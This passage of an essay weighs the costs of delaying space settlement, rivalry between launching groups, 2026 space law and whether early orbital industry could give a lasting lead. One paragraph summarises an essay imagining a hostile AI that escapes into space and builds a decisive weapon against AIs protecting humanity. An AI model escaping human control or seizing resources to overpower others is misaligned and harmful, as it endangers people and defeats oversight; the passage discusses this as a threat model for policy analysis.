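Settlers might also meet aliens, which Olson leaves out of his model but considers possible and perhaps quite likely. If defence is strong, the border between two expanding civilisations would stay roughly where their frontiers met. If both advance at half the speed of light and one starts a thousand years late, the border moves by only 250 light years, far less than the distance between neighbouring galaxies. Competition with aliens is therefore no reason to hurry on a human timescale.

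### What a delay costs

The reachable region's radius shrinks by about one comoving light year each year, which gives Ord's annual loss rate of one part in 5 billion. At that rate, about four galaxies become unreachable each year, and the region loses 2% of its volume in 100 million years and 20% in a billion. The loss slows as space expands, so a fuller calculation gives about 17% for the billion years.

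Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" argues against haste, even though it estimates that each second of delay loses an enormous number of lives. Delay loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction or another permanent failure could lose all of it. Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk of such a failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. With Ord's figure for lost volume, the break-even delay for the same reduction is about 50 million years. At that rate, spending a thousand years thinking before launch would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of permanent failure by more than one in 5 million.

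The calculation assumes that waiting is otherwise safe. If civilisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying itself each year, the expected loss from that risk during a year of waiting is about 500,000 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. *Space settlement and the time of perils* discusses the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that reducing one risk achieves little if many others remain. The argument is weaker if humanity is passing through a dangerous period that will end. Settling space might help to end it, since few disasters could strike several star systems at once.

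A handful of self-sufficient settlements around nearby stars would provide most of this protection without deciding what happens to billions of galaxies. But each settlement could eventually launch its own probes. Any agreement to wait would then need the consent of people who take years to reach by radio, and it would be harder to enforce.

### When rivalry makes waiting unstable

Even groups that would all gain from waiting might launch early for fear that another will launch first. Suppose two groups could each take half of the accessible universe, and a galaxy is worth g times as much if its settlers have thought carefully about what to do with it. If both groups wait, each gets 0.5g. If one launches immediately and takes 90%, it gets 0.9. Waiting is stable only if g is greater than 1.8. Even then, each group has to trust the other, because a group that waits alone ends up with a tenth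 of the galaxies.

In a race to other galaxies, the first group to launch would probably lead by less than 90% to 10%. If its rival notices the launch and responds within ten years with equally fast probes, the first group will be at most ten years ahead in places that take hundreds of thousands of years to fill. It might then end up with close to half, so it would gain little by breaking the agreement. Rivals could therefore restrain each other by watching for launches and keeping their own launchers ready. However, a false alarm could set off launches that nobody can call back.

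A lead inside the solar system would be harder to overcome. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* imagines a hostile AI that escapes into space while the AIs that protect humanity stay on Earth. If the hostile AI can gather enough material to build a decisive weapon, the defenders lose, so the essay concludes that the defenders must mobilise enough resources to beat any weapon an enemy could build. This is a strong objection to staying on Earth and hoping that everyone else does too, but it does not justify launching to other galaxies, because the defenders need industry near the Sun, or a ban on rival industry with inspections good enough to enforce it.

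### What space law covers in 2026

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of outer space, including celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do there. It does not clearly say whether a company that mines an asteroid owns the metal. A 2015 American law lets American companies own what they extract. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, hold that extraction is not in itself appropriation. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, also by MacAskill, calls the American position very permissive and says it is unclear which private uses would break the treaty.

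The treaty's drafters were thinking about national claims to the Moon. They did not limit how much sunlight a company may collect in orbit around the Sun, or specify who may send a self-replicating probe to another star. MacAskill suggests that new space laws could allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. Such a restriction might meet little opposition now, because hardly anyone expects it to matter soon. The scientific exception would be hard to enforce, since a probe that can build a telescope from an asteroid can probably build a settlement too.

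MacAskill also proposes rules that take effect only after a specified event, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Other rules would expire unless governments renewed them. He cites Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started after five years, and the temporary terms helped to persuade other countries to join. Expiry dates suit a ban on settlement better than a permit to settle, because a government cannot reclaim a settled galaxy after the permit expires.

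Someone would eventually have to decide how to allocate what lies beyond the solar system. Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among the people now alive would give each about two and a half. People could trade their shares, but they would still have to settle whether future people and digital minds deserve a share, and who would enforce the claims of owners who stayed at home. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on governing space, many of them on nearer legal and defence issues.

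### Whether early space industry could give a lasting lead

Companies have begun to plan for computing in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. Through Project Suncatcher, Google is studying solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips, and Elon Musk has discussed building thousands of similar ones. A gigawatt data centre in orbit would need about 2.5 square kilometres of solar panels, compared with 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres for a full swarm.

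The gap could close quickly if machines in space began to copy themselves. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the area of collectors grows about 3.7-fold each year. If two companies grew at this rate, drew on the same material and did not interfere with each other, a one-year head start would leave the first with 79% of the total collector area, and a five-year head start would leave it with 99.9%. A company with nearly all the Sun's energy could dominate everyone else without fighting and could decide who launched to other stars.

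Orbital data centres would not give their owners this kind of lead, because their satellites are made on Earth and have to be launched on rockets. A large fleet would provide revenue, cheap launches and experience with repairs and cooling, which would help a company build the first self-replicating factory in space. But the rate of copying matters more than the size of the fleet. If one company began with 10 square kilometres of collectors and a rival began with 1 but copied them 10% faster, the rival would end up with about three-quarters of the swarm.

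Early industry could have a more lasting effect through the rules that develop around it. MacAskill recommends norms for small uses of space that would still be acceptable if those uses became very large. For example, a rule that lets each company keep the sunlight its panels catch is harmless while the panels cover a few square kilometres, but if it still applied once panels could build more panels, it would give most of the Sun's energy to whichever company grew fastest.
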